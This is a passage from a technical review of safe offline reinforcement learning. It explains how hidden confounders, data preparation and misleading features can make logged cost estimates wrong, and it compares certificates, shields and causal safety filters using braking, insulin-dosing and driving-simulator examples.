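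The method has at most a 10% chance of both issuing a certificate and choosing a group in which more than 25% of episodes are unsafe. The chance that a given certificate is false can be much higher. In Ant, a running-robot task, the method certified a group in fewer than 1% of random draws, and all of those certificates were false. Dividing the 10% by the estimated rate of certification gives a more useful limit on the chance that a given certificate is false. For example, if the method would certify a group from a log half the time, that chance is at most 20%. In tests with 2,000 fresh draws of labels for each setting, the highest overall rate of false certification was 7.8%, within the 10% bound.

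The method certified a group in four of the fifteen DSRL tasks. For the other eleven, it returned a no-certificate result and trained on a smaller, cautious selection. More labels cannot help where even the highest-scoring episodes are more than 25% unsafe, as in the Hopper task. A stricter standard of 5% produced no certificates on any task, while 40% produced them on eight of the nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming analysed most closely.

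The finished policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, including tasks with uncertified selections. Policies that imitated only the episodes truly within the limit also succeeded on 12, but this method needs a label on every episode in the log. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which uses a cost for every recorded step, succeeded on 5. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on the certified selections, all 36 runs stayed within the limit. Some of the finished policies that met the limit did little of the task. On PointButton1, where a robot has to press buttons, the policy earned a reward of −0.10, compared with 7.45 for a policy that imitated the whole log.

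The three failures show the distance between clean records and a safe policy:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost of the method's policy | Cost after imitating only safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 58.9 | 37 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 87.2 | 44.2 |

In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the chosen episodes were unsafe, well below the 25% standard, yet the policy's cost was almost three times the limit. A policy that imitates safe episodes imperfectly can drift into states absent from those episodes. Haroon and Fleming also computed bounds on the average cost of the finished policies, which confirmed that ten of the fifteen stayed within the limit. But these bounds cannot be computed before deployment because they require episodes in which the policy acts. All the labels in the study came from the simulator's cost function. Human judges would make mistakes, and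 Haroon and Fleming tested the effect of such mistakes only by adding artificial errors.

### What each guarantee takes for granted

| Method | What it guarantees | With what probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | The released policy's average reward is at least the user's minimum | At least $1-\delta$ for each release (95% in the tests) | Known logging probabilities; unchanged environment |
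| Seldonian insulin algorithm | The new policy does not increase the average of a harm that the user defined | About 95%, since the t-test is approximate | Known logging probabilities; a log that covers every candidate; unchanged environment |
| SPIBB | The new policy's value is at most $\zeta$ below the old policy's | At least $1-\delta$ | Full recording of the state; a known old policy; unchanged environment |
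| Shield from records | Each allowed action leaves a way to keep later risk within $\theta$ | At least 90% in the tests | Full recording of the state; known unsafe states and possible transitions; a safe enough action in every state; unchanged environment |
| Certified Safety Curation | At most 25% of the chosen training episodes went over the limit | At most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate | Labels that are correct and on a random sample of the log |

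The probabilities in the third column cover only chance results, one of the four kinds of spurious correlation. The assumptions rule out the other three, but an analyst has to accept those assumptions before the calculation starts, and the test cannot show that they are false.

| Assumption | Spurious correlation that it excludes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known logging probabilities | Hidden confounders | Drivers saw ice that the log omits |
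| Full recording of the state | Hidden confounders, and distortions from preparing the records | Four-hour averages hide when glucose rose |
| Unchanged environment | Features that accompany success in the log but not in deployment | Roads freeze under a clear sky, when nobody needs wipers |

The analyst can be sure that the probabilities are "known", as the first row requires, only if a program chose the logged actions and stored its probabilities, as in the insulin experiment. When people produced the log, the analyst can only estimate the probabilities from the recorded columns. The drivers' log omits the ice, so the estimated probability of light braking is one half. With 8,000 test trips, the 2015 algorithm would put the lower bound for always braking lightly at 92.4% of trips without a crash. This is above the drivers' 88%, so the company would release the policy with 95% confidence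 that it was safer than the drivers, but it would avoid a crash on only 79% of trips. If each record included the driver's true probability on that road, 90% or 10%, the weights would match those that corrected the log when the ice was known, and the test would reject light braking.

High-confidence policy improvement does not need the full state when the true logging probabilities are known. It weights whole sequences, so its answer is valid even if ice lasts the entire trip and never appears in the log. SPIBB and the shield estimate the chance of each next state from the current one, so a missing column makes their estimates wrong. Both would also model a table of four-hour averages as the real process and compute tight intervals around transitions that never happen. Importance sampling has trouble with such a table too, because a block that merges several decisions has no single logging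 probability.

A test on held-back records can catch a policy that relies on a misleading feature if the log contains enough exceptions. If some logged roads froze under a clear sky, a policy that brakes according to the wipers would crash on those trips, and its estimated score would fall. The guarantees rest on the assumption that the environment does not change, so they do not cover cases in which the exceptions become more common after deployment. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, and noted that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason.

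Certified Safety Curation needs none of these three assumptions because it only counts past episodes. For the same reason, its certificate doesn't cover what a policy trained on those episodes will do. Suppose the braking company keeps only the 8,805 trips without a crash. The drivers braked lightly on 53% of them. A policy that imitates these trips without seeing the ice would crash on about 16% of its own trips, compared with 12% for the drivers.

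## When the safety estimate is itself spurious

Developers who add a cost limit to offline learning usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The log records costs correctly.
2. A policy's future cost, as estimated from the log, equals its cost in deployment.
3. Training keeps the estimated cost under the limit.
4. Therefore the policy's cost in deployment will be under the limit.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. A developer can check the third by computing the estimate, but whether the first two are true depends on how the data was collected.

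Cost records can be wrong when developers infer the costs from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. Most trips have zero cost and a few have a very high one, but the usual formula for learning from comparisons produces symmetric costs without that long tail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows that the inferred average can fall below the limit when the true average is above it. Suppose 99 trips in 100 have zero cost and one, an accident, has a cost of 500. The average is 5, which breaks a limit of 3. A model that ranks all the trips correctly but gives the accident a cost of 100 puts the average at 1, within the limit.

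Even with correct cost records, each of the four kinds of spurious correlation can make the estimated cost differ from the cost in deployment.

### Chance, data preparation and misleading features

Suppose a state has twenty possible actions, each of which leads to a crash 20% of the time, and the log has 25 records of each. An action passes a 12% crash limit if at most three of its 25 records are crashes, which happens about 23% of the time. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the twenty passes, and the learner may then use an action that passed. With 2,500 records of each action, almost certainly none would pass.

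Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, identify biased cost estimates as one reason methods that learn from stored experience break their limits. The effect can be small on benchmarks. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), stopping a cost critic's training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps raised violations only slightly. That experiment weakened the critic but didn't change the logged data, so it doesn't test what happens when risky actions are rare in the data. More data, or an upper bound on the cost, can deal with chance errors.

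Neither more data nor a penalty based on variation in the cost helps if data preparation has removed the cost. For example, if four-hour averages hide an insulin pump wearer's episodes of low blood sugar, the prepared log shows a cost of zero. Logs from a million such wearers would also show zero, leaving no variation to penalize. Developers can avoid this error by computing the cost from the raw readings before averaging, but the averaged states may still cause the lows to be attributed to the wrong insulin doses.

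A cost critic can also rely on a feature that is only correlated with safety. Suppose the braking log records both ice and wiper use, and drivers had the wipers on for 98% of icy roads and 2% of dry ones. A policy that brakes lightly when the wipers are off and hard when they are on has a crash rate of 11.2%, so it meets a 12% limit, and it would also do so on held-out records. If half of the icy roads in the new region freeze under a clear sky, this policy's crash rate there is 16%. A policy that responds to the ice itself stays at 11% in both regions.

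Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested cost limits under this kind of change. They trained policies on 2,000 recorded drives by programs that varied in aggressiveness, all in the MetaDrive simulator, then tested the policies in traffic 1.5 times as dense. The cost limit was 1 per drive. A collision or leaving the road adds 1 and ends the drive, and speeding adds a smaller amount at every step.

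| Method | Cost, original traffic | Cost, denser traffic | Drives completed, original | Drives completed, denser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 6.22 | 79% | 39% |
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0% | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 0.90 | 90% | 82% |

The Lagrangian method met the cost limit in the original traffic but exceeded it sixfold in denser traffic. Because a collision ends the drive, most of that cost must have come from speeding. Constraints-penalised Q-learning stayed under the limit in dense traffic because the car barely moved from the start.

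FUSION, the new method, learns which earlier variables affect each later one. It also learns a representation in which two situations are similar only if their rewards, costs and next states are similar. Without this second part, its cost was 3.46 in the original traffic and 5.60 in the denser traffic. FUSION's average cost stayed within the limit, but it failed to complete 18% of drives in dense traffic. The method also needs a log with good coverage, and the experiments did not include hidden confounders.

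### A 12% crash limit on icy roads

Suppose the company whose drivers' log doesn't record ice requires a crash rate of at most 12%, about what the drivers achieved.

| Policy | Crash rate estimated from the log | True crash rate | Decision based on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake lightly | 5.8% | 21% | Allow |
| Choose light or hard by coin flip | 11.95% | 15.75% | Allow |
| Always brake hard | 18.1% | 10.5% | Reject |

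Using the log's figures, the company approves the two policies that actually exceed the 12% limit and rejects the one that meets it. A random mixture must brake lightly at least 49.6% of the time to meet the limit by the log's figures, but at most 14.3% of the time to meet it by the true figures. Every mixture the company approves therefore actually exceeds the limit.

Adding the limit can therefore cause crashes. Suppose the reward favours short stopping distances, so that a learner without a limit would always brake hard and crash 10.5% of the time. With the limit, the learner has to brake lightly about half the time, and its crash rate rises to 15.7%.

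Allowing for hidden confounding makes the company more careful. Under the simple bound of Kallus and Zhou, the worst-case crash rate for light braking exceeds 12% once Γ is above about 2.2. The sharp bound is $2.9\% \times (1+\Gamma)$, which exceeds 12% once Γ is above about 3.1. The true Γ is 9, so a company that assumed a value near it would reject light braking under either bound.

But a worst-case limit can only turn an approval into a rejection. Hard braking's estimated crash rate is 18.1% with no confounding, and its worst case rises with Γ, so the company would not approve it at any Γ. At Γ = 9, the company would approve neither action and would have to keep the drivers. Their crash rate of 11.95% is the only figure the log measures directly, because the log records their driving.

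*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) replaces the cap with the analyst's assumptions about where hidden confounding may occur and which next states are possible. In one of its medical examples, ordinary estimates favour a treatment that doctors give less often, while worst-case estimates favour the other. On the braking log, where both a crash and a safe trip are always possible, the worst cases without a cap are 52.9% and 59.1%, and neither action would pass.

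Kausik and colleagues show that, over many decisions, the gap can be impossible to close from the log even when the confounding is capped. Their example has two environments that produce identical logs but differ in value. If that value were a cost and the safety limit lay between the two figures, any rule that used only the log would give the wrong answer in one of the environments.

An exact correction avoids this. The methods that use a column for ice, or brake pressure, to recover the true crash rates apply unchanged to costs, because a cost is also an outcome. The corrected estimates are 21% for light braking and 10.5% for hard braking, so the 12% limit rejects only light braking.

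### A safety filter built on causal estimates

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) combines such corrections with a filter that checks each action in deployment. It starts with an example of a log that overstates safety. A hidden condition is present half the time, and one action is always safe without it but safe only 10% of the time with it. Because the logger never takes that action when the condition is present, the log shows a perfect safety record for it. The action is safe only 55% of the time when a policy takes it whether or not the condition is present.

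A drug that doctors never give to patients with a certain allergy would produce such a log if nobody recorded the allergy. The Γ bounds would not reveal the problem. They reweight the recorded failures, and the log has none, so the worst case is still perfect safety at any finite Γ. No finite Γ describes this log anyway, because the odds of the action are zero when the condition is present. A bound with no cap on Γ would put the action's safety between 25% and 100%, since the logger took it in a quarter of cases.

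Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy $\pi$. Rewrite the log so that a run earns 1 at the end if it was safe throughout and 0 otherwise. If a run becomes unsafe, freeze its state at that point, so that it can't earn the 1 by recovering later.
2. Estimate $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ from the rewritten log with a causal method that allows for the hidden condition. With these rewards, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability of staying safe to the end after taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$.
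3. In deployment, permit an action only if it is at least as safe as the reference policy's average action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a')\right]$$

4. Among the permitted actions, take the one closest to what a second policy, designed for performance, would have chosen.

If the reference policy starts with a probability above $1-\epsilon$ of finishing the run safely, and every action meets the condition, then the long-term probability of safety, averaged over runs, stays at or above $1-\epsilon$. This is because a permitted action never lowers that probability on average. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues lacks this property, since it can allow a 19% risk at each of five states in a row.

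The filter always permits at least one action, because the highest safety estimate is at least as high as the average. This holds even when the estimates are wrong or every action is dangerous. If a car is sliding towards a wall and its two options have a 2% and a 4% chance of avoiding it, the filter permits the second. The filter can also block a very safe action. If two actions are 99.8% and 99.9% safe and the reference policy uses both, the filter blocks the first.

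The condition is only as reliable as the estimate of $Q$. Suppose the reference policy chooses between light and hard braking by a coin flip. The true probabilities of avoiding a crash are 79% for light braking and 89.5% for hard braking, which average 84.25%, so the filter permits only hard braking. The log's figures are 94.2% for light and 81.9% for hard, which average about 88.05%, so the filter permits only light braking. The theorem would also seem to apply to an 88% safety target, because the estimated average is above it, but the reference policy's true probability of avoiding a crash is 84.25%.

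Jing and Nakahira tested the method on a simulated slippery road, with runs of ten steps and a target of 80% safety. The car has to keep to a speed limit that changes along the road. At each step it chooses one of five accelerations, from hard braking to gentle speeding up, and a slippery surface weakens the effect. The log comes from simulated drivers who sense how slippery the road is and brake harder when it is worse, but it doesn't record the slipperiness. Jing and Nakahira compared their filter with an existing one, a control barrier function, that used the logged statistics. Each controller accelerated as much as its filter allowed, in 100 simulations of 100 runs each. The new filter met the target, but the existing one missed it even though its own condition, computed from the log, was satisfied at each step.

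However, the new filter did not learn its estimates from the log. Jing and Nakahira gave it an unbiased estimate of $Q$, reasoning that existing causal methods can produce one. The experiment shows that the filter works with an unbiased estimate, but does not test how well it would work with a learned one. The two controllers also used different kinds of condition, so the difference in their results is not due only to better estimates.

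For the learning step, they point to *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022), which uses front-door adjustment at every decision. This method needs a recorded intermediate step that carries the whole effect of the action, and a hidden condition that past actions do not influence. On the simulated road, a random error changes the chosen force before the slippery surface weakens it, so logging the force after that error would provide the intermediate step. On a real road, anti-lock brakes or ice that lasts the whole trip would violate one of the method's two assumptions.

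### Policies that meet new patients

A policy can also break its safety limit when the estimate was accurate for the people it learned from. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator of type 1 and type 2 diabetes in which policies recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained policies with eight algorithms for constrained decision processes, by trial in the simulator rather than from logged data. Each policy learned from one virtual patient in its age group and was tested on nine others.

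The researchers' example targets are glucose in the normal range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of the seven met either one on new patients. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, fell from 85.3% of the time in range to 75.2%, and its risk index rose from 4.07 to 6.23. The eighth algorithm did badly on all patients. Training on one patient is a severe test, and the evaluation also ran for seven days instead of one, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the policies' safety failed to carry over even without hidden confounders or missing records.

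The researchers then added a shield that works in deployment:

1. It takes the policy's most likely doses and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. For each pair, a learned model predicts the patient's glucose over a short horizon. The model adapts to the patient by reweighting a set of typical glucose responses to fit recent readings.
3. The shield makes a pair less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 above the usual limit for low glucose, or rises too high.
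4. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield ignores the predictions, blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

Of the 24 combinations of three treatment types and eight algorithms, 2 met both targets without the shield and 14 did with it. The largest gains were in type 2 patients with pumps, where PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose by 14 points to 93%. Among type 2 patients without pumps, the shield raised time in range slightly for three of the algorithms but made glucose more erratic. The shield did almost nothing for the algorithm that already performed badly, because it can only choose among the policy's candidate actions.

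Kwon and colleagues prove that a permitted action keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if, with that same probability, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than the 10-point margin. In practice, the shield only discourages risky actions and can still select one. The condition on the predictor is also the earlier assumption that estimates from records match what happens in deployment, applied to glucose instead of cost. Here the predictor learned from records that a program had produced from observed readings, so the records don't reflect the unrecorded reasons behind people's decisions.

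Suppose instead that the shield learned from a wearer's log that doesn't record meals. An extra dose lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, but nine times in ten the wearer takes it with food that raises glucose by the same amount, so the log shows an average drop of 6 after a dose. At a glucose of 120, the shield would predict 114 and permit the dose. Without food, glucose would fall to 60. The prediction would be 54 points too high, which exceeds the 10-point margin.

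### Limits that need no estimate from records

Some limits do not depend on the log. An engineer can set them from medical knowledge or physics, so a hidden confounder in the log cannot distort them.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a single insulin dose | A huge dose caused by a wildly wrong estimate | Several permitted doses close together, a permitted dose without food, too little insulin |
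| Pump that stops when glucose is low | More insulin during a low | The effect of insulin already in the body |
| Speed limit | Crashes at very high speed | Crashes at permitted speeds on ice |
| Filter based on equations of motion | Actions that the equations show to be dangerous | Dangers that depend on something nobody measures, such as grip |

In the usual physics model, a car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, it is about 14 metres on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7, and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. To stop within 14 metres on ice, the car can't go faster than about 19 km/h. If it can't detect ice, it would have to keep to that limit everywhere. A fixed limit has to be set for the worst case of whatever the system does not measure, which reduces performance. A sensor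 for grip would help more than a better learning algorithm.

Dose caps also miss harm from undertreatment. Two of the four hazards that Festor and colleagues counted in the sepsis records were failures to treat low blood pressure, which no maximum dose prevents. A minimum dose would prevent them, but some patients should not be treated, and the rule would need a way to exclude them.

Fixed rules that intervene actively can also cause harm. Kwon and colleagues compared their predictive shield with one that overrode the policy at fixed levels of glucose and active insulin. The fixed-rule shield often made control worse than no shield. It gave large insulin corrections for high glucose, which caused lows, and then gave meals to treat the lows, so glucose swung back and forth. It did better than the predictive shield only when the underlying policy was poor.

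Physics-based filters have strong guarantees but often need an accurate model of the system. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) note that most chemical processes have no detailed simulation because simulations are expensive to build and maintain. For a simulated polymer reactor, they instead trained a cost model on logged data and used it to nudge each action of an offline-trained policy towards lower predicted cost. The corrected policy could outperform conventional control and stayed stable in all three test scenarios. But the correction and the policy are learned from the same data, so they can share an error. The data in this study came from automatic controllers with randomly varied settings, whereas operators in a real plant may have changed the settings because of a noise or a smell that the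 log omits.

*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) points out that a filter learned from logged data also changes which states the system reaches, because it replaces some of the policy's actions. The states in deployment then differ from those in the data.

### How little work combines the two

Few researchers have combined causal estimation with safety limits over a sequence of decisions. FUSION does so for misleading features, and Jing and Nakahira do so for hidden confounders. Jing and Nakahira wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously used causal reinforcement learning to quantify long-term risk for a safety certificate. The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues sorts causal reinforcement learning into five areas, none of which is safety constraints.

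Research on confounding and research on safety constraints are still proceeding separately. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on the worst transitions compatible with confounded demonstrations. This substantially improves success at reaching goals, but their problem has no cost limit. Keswani and colleagues describe the usual formulation of safe offline reinforcement learning as limiting both expected cost and distance from the behaviour policy, but neither limit corrects for confounding.

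There is more research on single decisions, mostly about a stricter definition of harm. Suppose a drug helps 80% of one group of patients and harms the other 20%, while in a second group it helps 60% and harms nobody. The average benefit is the same in both groups. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, use this example to argue for capping the *harm rate*, the share of people who do worse with the treatment than they would have without it.

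Nobody can observe this rate directly, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Even a perfect randomised trial can only narrow it to a range. Hard braking has a crash rate of 10.5% and light braking 21%, but the share of all trips that crash under hard braking and would have been safe under light braking could be anywhere from 0% to 10.5%. Wu and colleagues propose a cautious rule that applies the cap to the top of the range, and a less cautious one that uses expert opinion about how closely a person's two possible outcomes are related.

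*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) treats each decision as a statistical test. Its rule treats a person only if the evidence against harm to them is strong enough, and the probability of both treating and harming a new person stays below a chosen level. In a randomised experiment, this guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no assumption about how outcomes arise. With observational data, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the data include every confounder.

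Wu and colleagues make the same assumption about confounders, as do Li, Wu and Shi (2026), who extend the idea to many decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the harm rate of each recorded action relative to a reference action, subtract a multiple of that rate from the reward, and run fitted Q-iteration with the adjusted reward. If the company applied this method to the drivers' log with light braking as the reference, the method would penalize hard braking, the safer choice, because hard braking looks worse in the log.

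*Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (2022) comes closer to a remedy for one-off decisions. It presents methods for learning whom to treat under a limit on treatment costs, though these costs are resources rather than injuries. It also suggests that the methods may extend to instrumental variables, which can correct for hidden confounders.

The benchmarks are one likely reason for the gap. D4RL's logs of walking and hopping robots come from programs that had access to the recorded state, and DSRL uses the same simulator for its records and its tests. A method that corrects for hidden confounders would therefore probably gain little on either. A useful benchmark would need a logger with information that the log omits, a cost limit, and test runs that reveal the true cost. The slippery-road simulation has all three, but the filter that met its target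 there did not have to learn from the log.
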